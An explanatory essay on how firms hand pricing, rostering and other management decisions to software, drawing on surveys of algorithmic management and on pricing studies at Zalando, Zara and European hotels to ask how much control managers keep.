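# How firms hand decisions to automated systems, and what control managers keep

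## How a firm hands a decision to software

Firms now give software many decisions that managers used to make, such as what to charge for a product, who works which shift, where warehouse staff should go, which job applicants get an interview, and when to buy or sell a share. Algorithmic management means software, with or without AI, that fully or partly does tasks managers used to do, such as instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. Firms usually hand over a decision in steps, starting with software that gives advice and moving towards software that acts automatically. It can be hard to tell how much control a manager still has after each step, partly because her job description may not change.

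Suppose an online shop has 400 winter coats left in January, and someone has to set next week's discount.

### Five degrees of handover

At first the manager decides alone. She looks at the stock and last week's sales, remembers how the coat sold a year ago, and picks 20%.

Then the firm buys an advisory system, whose output takes effect only if a person accepts it. On Monday the screen shows 30% beside the coat, and the old price stays until she clicks. Changing or refusing the recommendation is called an override. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow, and it depends on how close the final decision must be to the recommendation to count as followed. If she sets 28%, she has followed the software under a five-point tolerance but overridden it under an exact-match rule, so two firms whose managers behave identically can report very different adherence.

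The next step is the default decision, which takes effect unless a person intervenes. A manager's screen may look the same as before, but if she is too busy to check it, the software's price now takes effect instead of the old price staying in place. The fashion retailer Zalando priced most of its products this way during the period studied in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024).

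After that, the manager may see only exceptions. The coat reaches her only if it triggers a rule, such as one that flags discounts above 50%. A firm can make this change without buying anything new by switching on auto-accept, a setting that approves recommendations without review when they fall within preset limits. The product is still described in its manual as an advisory system, but it works like an automatic one for every coat within the limits. These limits are a kind of guardrail, a preset limit on what the software, or the person overriding it, may do.

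The last design is hard enforcement, in which the system prevents managers from departing from its decision or tightly limits how far they can. A manager who sees 30% and knows a reason it is wrong can still enter only a number between 28% and 32%. Amazon planned this kind of enforcement for software that assigns warehouse staff, according to internal documents described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻*. The company says managers make the final staffing decision.

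A firm can also fit a kill switch at any of these degrees. The switch halts an automated system at once and, in trading, cancels its open orders. It would stop the shop's software from repricing anything, but it could not put this one coat back to 20%.

Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. The best known, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels from human control to full automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that any such scale assumes more automation means less human control, whereas a good design can have a lot of both. The objection applies here, since a manager who sets the clearance target and lowest acceptable price for a winter range, and leaves thousands of individual discounts to software, may well have more influence on the season than one who enters each price by hand. So the five degrees are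 best read as describing one decision, the discount on one coat, and not a manager's influence over the business.

When a firm goes from treating software's output as advice to applying it by default, someone has chosen that change; the quality of the software does not dictate it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer, and argues that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action.

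### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists the standard terms for distinguishing the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over what is decided (real authority).

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The subordinate learns what the projects are worth with probability e. The boss learns it with probability E, and each increase in E takes her more effort than the last. When she knows, she picks the project she likes best. When she doesn't know and the subordinate does, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because overruling it without information could leave her with something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. This holds as long as their interests are close enough, as measured by α,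 the fraction of her best possible profit B that she can expect from the project the subordinate prefers.

The boss keeps looking for information until the marginal cost of looking equals (1 − αe)B, which is what she gains by knowing for herself instead of relying on the subordinate. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher e) or better aligned with her (higher α).

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. An invented example with software in the subordinate's place shows how far this can go. Suppose B is 1, looking costs E²/2, and α is 0.8. If the software finds a good discount for half the coats, the manager checks enough to form her own view on 60% of all coats. If it finds one for 90%, she forms her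 own view on only 28%. The share of coats priced on the software's recommendation alone then rises from 20% to about 65%, even though her access rights haven't changed.

She is behaving sensibly throughout, unlike a manager with automation bias, who accepts a machine's output without making checks that would have been worthwhile. The two look the same in the log, because each appears as a click on "accept". The layout of the screen also matters. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) reports that the hotel managers in its study found it easier to accept a recommended room price than to work out their own.

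The analogy with a subordinate fails in one respect. In the original model, a main reason to give up formal authority is that a subordinate who cannot be overruled works harder at finding good projects. Overruling software doesn't reduce its effort, so that reason mostly disappears. The other pressures still apply. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift real authority downwards, and a manager with 3,000 prices to approve by noon faces both. Interests can also diverge, for instance when the software maximises this week's revenue and the firm also cares how a 60% discount affects the brand.

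The model includes a version of the default decision, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can stop the project afterwards at a cost, so she steps in only when the loss is large. Once the coat is on sale at 30% off, the manager will probably leave the price alone if 25% would have been slightly better, but act if there should have been no discount. Moving from advice to default therefore tends to remove small corrections first, even though the manager is still allowed to make them.

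### What an override right is worth

The best case for keeping the manager involved is private information, something relevant that she knows and the software's data do not contain. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) has a clean example: a brand tells its contact at Amazon about a coming marketing blitz, and the manager raises the order to meet demand the algorithm did not expect. Against such cases stand the overrides that make things worse, and the time that reviewing takes. Per decision, the value V of an override right is roughly

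V = s[h·g − (1−h)·l] − c

where s is the share of decisions the manager overrides, h the share of those overrides that help, g the average gain from a good one, l the average loss from a bad one, and c the cost of review, averaged over all decisions.

The values in this example are also invented: s = 0.10, g = €5, l = €3 and c = €0.05. Out of 100 prices, the manager changes ten. If half of her changes help (h = 0.5), the five good ones gain €25 and the five bad ones lose €15. Review costs €5, which leaves a net gain of €5, so V is +€0.05 per price. If only four in ten help (h = 0.4), she gains €20 and loses €18, and after the €5 review cost V is −€0.03. The firm then does better on average by taking away her right to override, although four overrides in ten still help. With these values, the firm gains from keeping that right only if h is above 0.4375.

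In the losing case, the overrides themselves still make money, and the loss comes from the cost of reviewing the ninety prices she leaves alone. Another remedy is therefore to send her fewer prices. If a rule passed on only 20 in 100, and those 20 included all ten she would have changed, review would cost €1 instead of €5 and V would rise back to +€0.01. This is the argument for exceptions, but it depends heavily on the rule picking out the prices she would change. The rule runs on the software's data, which by definition excludes her private information, so it may never send her the coat she knows something about.

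Evidence from demand forecasting, where planners adjust the software's estimate of how much a firm will sell, suggests that values of h near one half are realistic. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. This share differs somewhat from h because it counts products rather than overrides and measures accuracy rather than euros. They also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, which counts against the best case above. Planners appeared to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues.

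A single h also hides how the value of an adjustment varies with its size. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, which covers more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. If the same is true of prices, which it may not be, the box that accepts only 28% to 32% is a poor design, because it allows only small changes and blocks the larger ones that are most likely to help.

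The formula treats each decision as separate. But CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from an economics consultancy, points out that overrides also change the sales data from which a pricing algorithm learns. And g is an average over the period the firm measured, so it leaves out rare errors that didn't occur in that period. If the software misreads a missing price as zero and gives the coats away, catching that error may be worth more than a year of ordinary overrides.

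### How sensible steps add up

Each move along the five degrees can look justified by the data available at the time. Advice comes first partly because people accept it more readily. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 200 laboratory participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. About 53% adopted it when it would set every price for the round of play, and about 82% did when they could override it. The right to override therefore helps a firm get people to start using the software.

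Later the firm notices that managers accept most recommendations and that clicking through them takes time, so it makes the software's price the default. Then somebody works out that reviewing every price costs more than it yields, and managers see only exceptions. Finally an analyst measures h, gets 0.4, and recommends enforcement, so software ends up running pricing without anyone having decided that it should.

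Each step can change the numbers behind the next one. A manager who looks at fewer coats may come to know less about them, so her remaining overrides get worse and the case for removing them gets stronger. Her overrides could also improve, since she has more time for each price she does see. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between firms. Enforcement has a more certain effect. Once managers cannot override the software, the firm stops learning what their overrides would have been worth. If the software later gets worse, h may rise well above the tipping point without the firm having any record of it, unless the firm lets managers log their objections or override a random sample of decisions.

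Amazon's retail buying went through much of this sequence. Until about 2012, its vendor managers, who dealt with the brands, did much of the forecasting and ordering by hand. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, the company then added machine predictions to their work tools as an aid. The programme was named "Hands off the Wheel" in 2015, and senior leaders soon set high targets for the share of actions staff should leave entirely to the system. The company discouraged manual changes, and some needed a category manager's approval. The Los Angeles Times similarly reports that overriding the system was easy at first, but that anyone who did it later had to justify it, which made people reluctant. One former vendor manager, Elaine Kwon, thought the software made better decisions. She may be right,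 but both accounts rely mainly on people who worked at Amazon, and neither has figures on whether the discouraged overrides had been good ones.

For every kind of decision that firms hand over, it therefore matters whether managers can override the software, whether they do, and whether overriding improves the result. Managers may have a formal right to override that they can't use in practice. A low count of overrides could mean that the software is good, that managers are overloaded, or that they disagree but would rather not write the justification. Whether overriding improves the result is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened under the software's own decision, and firms ordinarily record only the price they actually charged.

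## How common automated management decisions are

Estimates of how many firms use algorithmic management range from 14.5% in a survey of European firms to 90% in a survey of American ones. The surveys took place within about a year of each other, so most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers chose to count. Few of them tried to measure whether firms had handed decisions over to the software. It is much harder to find out whether a manager ever changes the rosters than whether a firm has rostering software.

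### What employers report

The 90% figure comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on telephone interviews conducted between June and August 2024 with 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* groups the survey's 15 possible uses of software into instruction, monitoring and evaluation. The four instruction uses are allocating work schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients to workers and giving task instructions. The seven monitoring uses include tracking working time and speed, location, fatigue and the tone of phone calls. The four evaluation uses are setting targets, rewarding good performance, punishing poor performance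 and keeping a leaderboard. A firm counted as an adopter if it had software for any of the 15 uses.

| Share of firms with a tool | Any use | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Overall adoption differs little among the four European countries, ranging from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. Allocating schedules and allocating activities both belong to the instruction group, so the share in the instruction column is the maximum for each. At most 69% of the European firms had software that allocates schedules, and the true share is lower if some firms in that group used software only to pass on task instructions.

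The American figures are oddly uniform. If about 90% of firms have each kind of tool and 90% have any tool at all, then nearly all American firms that monitor workers with software also evaluate them with it. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, whereas European firms most often had three to five and Japanese firms most often had one. American firms may buy large software packages that do everything on the list. American managers may also have been more willing to say yes on the phone, although they did not say yes to everything. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, notes that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, against 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

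Firms were more cautious about automating decisions that could hurt someone. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance, while 14% used it to punish poor performance.

### What managers said about their own control

The OECD reports that 60% of managers thought the software had improved the quality of their decisions, and attributes this to better information, faster decisions and more autonomy in making them.

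The finding about autonomy is hard to interpret because "autonomy" could mean freedom from one's boss, freedom from the software, or having fewer routine decisions to make. For example, a store manager whose software shows the overtime budget may no longer have to call her regional office before adding a shift. That is a real gain, but she could report it whether or not she can change the roster the software writes.

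Nearly two-thirds (64%) of managers who used the tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong (28%), followed by not being able to follow the tool's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). Sixty percent said the tools improved their decisions, so if both questions went to the same people, at least 24% saw an improvement and also reported a problem.

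Unclear accountability and opaque logic can both discourage a manager from overriding the software. If she can't tell why it put six people on Tuesday's late shift, she will struggle to tell whether the assignment is a mistake or has a good reason she hasn't thought of. If nobody has settled who answers for a bad roster, accepting the software's version may also be safer for her. The true share of managers who can't follow the logic may be higher than 27%, because those who accept every recommendation without looking have no occasion to notice the problem.

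Managers' own reports of decision quality also need some caution. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to say the tools had no effect on bias or increased it. The tools may differ between countries, but managers' prior expectations could also explain the pattern in their answers.

Almost 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the software. The OECD's list of such measures consists of risk assessments, audits, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaints channel, and consultation of workers or their representatives. The list does not include a right to override the software, so a firm could have every listed measure and still use hard enforcement.

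### Why 90% overstates the handover

The OECD attributes the high adoption rates to its broad definition of algorithmic management, which includes collecting data on workers without processing it. A firm that uses an electronic time clock but has supervisors write every roster by hand therefore counts as an adopter, as does a firm whose software assigns every shift without a manager's involvement.

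The count also includes tools that do not use AI, such as a spreadsheet-like program that rotates staff through early and late shifts by a fixed rule. The 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many American firms have AI managing their workers. Whether a tool uses AI matters less for the handover of decisions than it does for the law, because a simple fixed rule can take a decision away from a manager as completely as a machine-learning model can.

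The more serious limitation is that a firm would give the same answer about allocating work schedules whether its software only proposes rosters or prevents managers from changing them. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, concluded that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. If so, the typical adopter's software mostly advises managers, though they may still accept nearly everything it recommends.

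The number of firms using the software is also a poor guide to how many workers or decisions it affects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 79 of 100 equally large firms use rostering software, each for 30% of its staff. The software then rosters only about 24% of the workers at the 100 firms.

The 15 uses also leave out some of the decisions that firms have automated most fully. The survey covers only software that manages workers, so it excludes software that sets prices or places trades. The list also omits software that screens job applicants.

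### What workers report

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers instead of managers and asked a narrower question. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The interviewers asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did tasks that managers or supervisors typically do.

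About 24% of workers said that a digital system automatically allocated their rosters or shift hours, and 21% said that one allocated their tasks. Thirteen percent received automatic rewards such as points or prizes, 12% appeared on an automatic ranking, and 10% had to follow automated instructions. For 7%, a system could automatically cancel shifts because of a low performance score. Software set the pace of work for 5% and allocated work by customer ratings for 4%. On average, workers were subject to slightly less than one of these eight practices.

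The two surveys share four countries:

| Country | Firms with at least one of 15 tools | Workers with automatically allocated hours | Workers with automatically allocated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Germany | 78% | 23% | 22% |
| Italy | 76% | 20% | 15% |
| Spain | 78% | 32% | 30% |

The figures for firms barely differ between countries, but a Spanish worker is about twice as likely as an Italian or French one to have tasks allocated automatically. This would make sense if nearly every firm above a certain size has some tool that qualifies, and countries differ mainly in how much firms let the tools do.

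Part of the gap between the columns comes from a deliberate choice of definition. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues treat digital monitoring separately, because they think a definition that combines time clocks with automated direction of workers makes the results hard to analyse. Monitoring of working hours alone affected 37% of EU workers, so including it would narrow the gap with the OECD's figures.

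Among these surveys, the wording "little or no human input" comes closest to measuring who decides, but workers often can't know. Someone whose shifts arrive on a phone app may reasonably call them automatic, even if a manager rearranged them before publishing. Workers may also think a supervisor chose the tasks she reads out, when software wrote the list and she never questioned it. It isn't clear which error is larger. The word "sometimes" also raises the figures, because a worker whose roster is automatic one week in ten can truthfully answer yes.

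Automatic direction was most common where people do physical work with a handheld device or in a vehicle. Workers who used only mobile devices were subject to an average of 1.62 of the eight practices, compared with 0.90 for those who used only computers. Among locomotive drivers, 41% said their hours were allocated automatically, and 41% said their tasks were, but these figures are rough because the researchers interviewed only 49 drivers.

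Other surveys of workers found higher shares. De Micheli and colleagues cite the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers, and a Eurobarometer poll that put the share at 51.3%. In Denmark, the European Working Conditions Survey found a share of 70%, while the Joint Research Centre's survey found that 24% of workers had their hours allocated automatically and 23% had their tasks allocated that way. The two surveys took place at about the same time, so the difference must be largely due to the questions they used.

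The 14.5% figure comes from a 2024 survey of firms about workplace risks, which De Micheli and colleagues also cite. The OECD also surveyed firms and got 79% in Europe, so asking employers instead of workers can't fully explain the gap. De Micheli and colleagues point to differences in wording, in the practices covered and in who answered. Firm size probably adds to the gap, because large firms adopt automated management more often and the OECD left out firms with fewer than 20 employees.

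In the United States, too, the share of workers who report automated management is much smaller than the share of firms with tools for it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that around a third of working adults reported automated management of their tasks and schedules, compared with the 90% of firms that have some tool.

Official statistics on AI do not settle how common automated management decisions are. In October 2026, the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), the second edition of its survey of businesses. The survey's stated aims are to measure how widely and deeply businesses adopt AI, what helps or hinders them, and what effects they report. These aims do not include measuring who makes the final decision.

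### Autonomy and understanding in British finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, asked about automation more directly in their fourth survey of AI, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included questions about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks in several steps.

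Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support human decisions. Agents could act within predefined rules at 46% of the firms and needed human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents that could start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The 2% figure could make automated management decisions seem rarer than they are, just as the OECD's 90% could make them seem more common. A firm can hand over many decisions without having a "broadly autonomous" agent, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may need no approval for individual actions, much like auto-accept in a pricing system. However, the most common agents were for coding and office productivity, and many of their actions are not management decisions. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades,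 starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the next year.

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), surveyed 118 firms and found that 55% of all AI uses had at least some automated decision-making, and 2% had fully autonomous decision-making. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than of AI uses, and it covers only agents. The matching figures therefore don't show that nothing changed in two years.

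In 2024, 46% of firms told the regulators that they partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms tended to understand bought-in models less well than their own. By 2026 outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35%. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on Financial Times coverage.

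These are firms' ratings of themselves, and experiments that test people's understanding are a better guide to what an individual manager knows. A firm's specialists may also understand a credit model when the manager who approves the loans does not. Of the firms that completed the 2026 questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of the systems in use.

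## Prices set inside one firm: fashion, hotels and home buying

Surveys can show that a firm has pricing software, but not whether its managers improve results when they overrule it. Zalando tested this by blocking managers' price changes for randomly chosen products and comparing the results with those for products where the changes went through. Huelden and colleagues, most of whom worked at Zalando, believe this was the first fully randomised experiment on the question in a firm's normal business.

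### How Zalando sets a discount

Products arrive on Zalando's site at full price, and software later starts reviewing their discounts every week. In the process researchers described in March 2024, a forecasting model first predicts how much of a product will sell in each country at each of 15 discount levels. An optimiser then picks the discount, from 0% to 70%, that should bring the most profit while still meeting the company's revenue target. Rules cap the discount and limit how far a price can move from one week to the next. The system sets a default discount for each country, so Norwegian and Spanish shoppers may see different discounts on the same coat.

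Each category manager looks after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. Usually once a week, the managers look at the software's prices and override the ones they think they can improve. Their overrides always lower the price. They also apply the same discount in every country, which saves work but ignores the differences between countries in the forecasts.

Pricing managers have to approve the overrides for their country in batches that can hold thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount fits the country's targets. They can stop a whole category from becoming too cheap, but they have no practical way to notice that one coat has the wrong price.

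Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. The overridden products therefore earned a little under half the company's average profit per euro of revenue. The managers may have picked products that were selling poorly anyway, so this doesn't prove that they chose badly.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

To limit the commercial risk, the researchers ranked the managers' proposed overrides by the difference in predicted profit margin between the manager's price and the software's, and experimented only on the bottom half. This half covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days they blocked the overrides on a random selection of product groups, without telling the category managers. They randomised groups of similar products because shoppers might otherwise switch from a coat whose override was blocked to a similar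 one that was discounted, which would distort the comparison.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The percentage rise in profit looks so large because total profit with the overrides was small, with some of these products making a profit on average and others a loss. Still, the managers had been selling a lot of clothes for very little profit.

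The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treated group, even those that looked promising. In the table, "n.s." marks results that are not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain them.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment (bottom half of overrides only) | −60% | +237% |
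| Larger experiment, all products | −4% (n.s.) | −4% (n.s.) |
| Larger experiment, overridden products | −38% | −13% (n.s.) |
| Overridden products, bottom half of ranking | −21% | +11% (n.s.) |
| Overridden products, top half of ranking | −51% | −32% |

The two experiments are compatible because they blocked different overrides. The smaller one blocked only those with poor predicted results, while the larger one blocked the good ones too. In the larger experiment, blocking the half with the worse predicted results again seems to have helped profit a little, but blocking the better half clearly did harm. Revenue fell sharply only for products whose prices managers had overridden. Across the whole range, where managers had overridden about 7% of prices, the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

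The effect on profit was not statistically significant, but it could still have been large. For overridden products, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 29% to a gain of about 4%, so managers' overrides may well have been raising profit overall.

A ranking built on the software's own forecasts can identify good human decisions, which is a little odd, because if the forecasts favoured 40% off, the optimiser should have chosen 40% itself. Huelden and colleagues think the guardrails explain this, though they did not test the explanation separately. The optimiser may not move a price too far in one week, but a category manager can, and when the forecast also supports her price, the override tends to pay. If this is right, part of what managers contribute is a second opinion that makes it safe to break a limit, rather than private information about fashion.

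Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount on clothes. Category managers often cut prices to clear stock, and blocking their overrides left more of it in the warehouse. If Zalando later had to sell those clothes at 70% off, lower profit in the following months would have offset some of the gain from blocking. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary that was on a co-author's website in April 2026, gives the same findings, and no revised results have replaced them.

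### From single prices to one setting

A month after that paper, other Zalando staff described much weaker human control of prices. Streeck, Gellert and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing* that the company could not guarantee human oversight at the scale and speed it needed, and had fully automated key operational questions. Both descriptions can be accurate, since managers left about 93% of prices alone. People controlled those prices through targets, such as a permitted range for the average discount in a country.

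Zalando has since changed how managers steer prices during sales campaigns, which take up about 35% of the year. In the old design, managers gave the optimiser a financial target for each country. According to Gouttes (2024), in *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, this was slow, and sometimes no set of prices could meet all the targets at once. Managers now choose one number, α, and the software works out each discount separately. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, give the rule. For each product, the software picks the discount d that maximises

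LTP(d) + α · NMV(d)

where LTP is long-term profit and NMV is net merchandise value, roughly revenue after returns and sales tax. So α is the amount of long-term profit the company will give up for one more euro of revenue now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving a coat from 20% to 30% off would bring in an extra €1,000 of revenue but cost €150 of long-term profit. With α at 0.1, the extra revenue counts for only €100 and the discount stays at 20%. With α at 0.2 it counts for €200, and the coat goes to 30%.

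Gouttes gives three reasons a person still has to choose α. Pricing managers answer for the financial targets, they have to coordinate with logistics and marketing, and they know about events missing from the data, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a football championship. But nobody can observe the right α directly, so managers rely on a chart that predicts revenue and profit at each setting. The chart uses the same forecasts as the prices, so a manager who doubts the forecast for winter coats can't use the chart to check it.

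The new system seems to increase profit. In 23 experiments in 12 countries between October 2023 and October 2024, it raised profit by 6% (95% interval 0.8% to 11%) compared with the older software's discounts, which staff had modified by hand. It did not significantly change revenue. The gain could come from better forecasts, a better objective or fewer manual changes, and the experiments can't separate these effects. Managers can still intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances, but Birr and colleagues don't report how often they do.

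The evidence from ASOS, another online fashion retailer, has the same problem. *Promotheus* (2022) reports that two pricing algorithms were far more profitable than experienced staff in a live test. Neither retailer's comparison tested whether staff could have improved the new software's prices, as some of Zalando's category managers had improved the old software's.

Managers who override the algorithm with an unusual price may also give the forecasting model data it lacks, a benefit that a two-week profit figure would miss. Gouttes points out that Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily, so the model has no examples of what would happen if it did. CRA reports that early overrides help by supplying such data, while later ones are most valuable when they correct the algorithm's errors.

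### The advice that Zara's managers refused

The Spanish fashion chain Zara used clearance-sale software that, unlike Zalando's, only advised managers. Each week it recommended a price for each category of clothes to the manager responsible for the country. Managers' incentive pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the advice without being forced. Zara tried the software in two countries in 2008, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. It then introduced the software country by country until 2012.

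Many managers did not follow the software's price recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined Zara's data from winter 2010 to winter 2013. In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of recommendations exactly, and franchise managers followed 46.4% exactly. When managers overrode a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. Often they cut a price that the software had advised leaving unchanged that week.

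The managers appear to have kept their old rule of thumb, which was to divide the remaining stock by weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. That rule clears the shelves but doesn't always bring in the most money. Suppose a manager has 600 shirts left. At €20 she would sell 400 and take €8,000, while at €12 she would sell them all and take €7,200. The tool would recommend €20, leaving 200 shirts unsold, which feels like a failure to someone who has spent years trying to sell everything. For each extra week the stock would last, managers of Zara's own stores became about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the tool.

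The two groups responded to workload in opposite ways. Each additional price to set within a product group made own-store managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, perhaps because they simplified the task by merging prices, as they had always done. It made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to override, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers left the harder problems to the tool, while own-store managers, who all worked at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of colleagues. A heavier workload therefore does not necessarily make managers more likely to accept the software's recommendations.

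Zara tried to raise adherence by changing the information it showed managers. In summer 2011 it began to show them how much of their stock's full-price value they had turned into clearance revenue. This had no clear effect, probably because a score such as 55 means little by itself. A year later Zara added each manager's score from the same week of the previous year for comparison. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the 46.4% baseline, relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

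The display may have had less effect than this suggests. Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so there was no comparison group, and own-store managers had helped to design the changes. Among franchises, adherence rose by 15 points for the quarter that started lowest and fell by 5 points for the quarter that started highest. Some movement of this kind would happen even with the old screen, because unusually low and high scores tend to move back towards the average.

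The cost of the overrides is also unclear. The 2008 trial suggests that the tool beat the old method on average, and revenue improved as adherence rose between 2010 and 2013. But nobody blocked Zara's overrides at random, so some may have been as profitable as the better half of Zalando's overrides. Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes.

### Why a hotel's adviser might exaggerate

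A manager may leave a bad price in place because changing it is a chore. In a December 2023 paper, Garcia and colleagues studied about 14 months of prices at nine European hotels, mostly small, family-run resorts. An outside company recommended the prices. The researchers avoided hotels next door to another of the company's clients, which reduces the concern about collusion that RealPage's rent software also raises.

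The recommended price for a room and date changed about once a week, but managers updated the actual price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Copying took one click, whereas entering a different price meant opening another screen. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a similar delay in a field experiment at a pharmacy chain, where store managers took two months to start using their new authority over prices.

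This reluctance gives the hotels' adviser a reason to exaggerate. The company advertises its clients' revenue gains, so it wants prices to change whenever a change would pay, and it doesn't bear the manager's effort. In the researchers' model, the best percentage change in a price since the last update is

p* = x + y + z

where x is what the algorithm can work out from its data, y is what the manager can learn with a little attention (that the chef is on leave, for example), and z is what she can learn only with more work. The hotel's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and p*. The manager sees the recommendation and decides whether to ignore it, pay attention and perhaps copy it, or do the extra work and set her own price.

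If the best price change is a rise of 10%, an honest adviser would recommend 10%, but recommending 12% makes a busy manager more likely to act. She will probably copy the 12%, however, which makes the room too expensive. The adviser's best exaggeration is the one where going slightly further would lose as much from copied errors as it would gain from extra updates. The researchers estimate that this is a factor of about 1.2 across the nine hotels, as in this example.

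The researchers had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from managers' behaviour. When managers set a price by hand, they changed it by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as if correcting for exaggeration. A dislike of large price changes could also explain this, but that seems unlikely, because when managers acted on a recommendation for a large change, they nearly always copied it. The factor of 1.2 still depends on the model being right.

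After counting managers' effort, the model estimates that the existing arrangement removed only 1% to 2% of what the hotels would have lost to wrong prices if they had never changed a price. Letting the algorithm set every price would remove 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. These percentages are shares of the loss from mispricing, not increases in revenue. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often, and about 10% each from honest recommendations and from saving managers' effort.

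The estimate for full automation is low because the algorithm lacks most of the relevant information. In the model, full automation removes a share of the loss equal to the share of variation in the best price that the algorithm's data can explain. The other 64% to 96% of that variation depends on things the managers could find out but rarely did, because it took too much effort. If it took little enough effort, the advisory arrangement would beat full automation.

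A hotel might do better still by using the software's price unless a manager changes it. This could capture most of the gain from speed while still letting managers act on the news about the chef. Garcia and colleagues did not estimate this option, and all their figures for automation are calculations rather than results from hotels that tried it.

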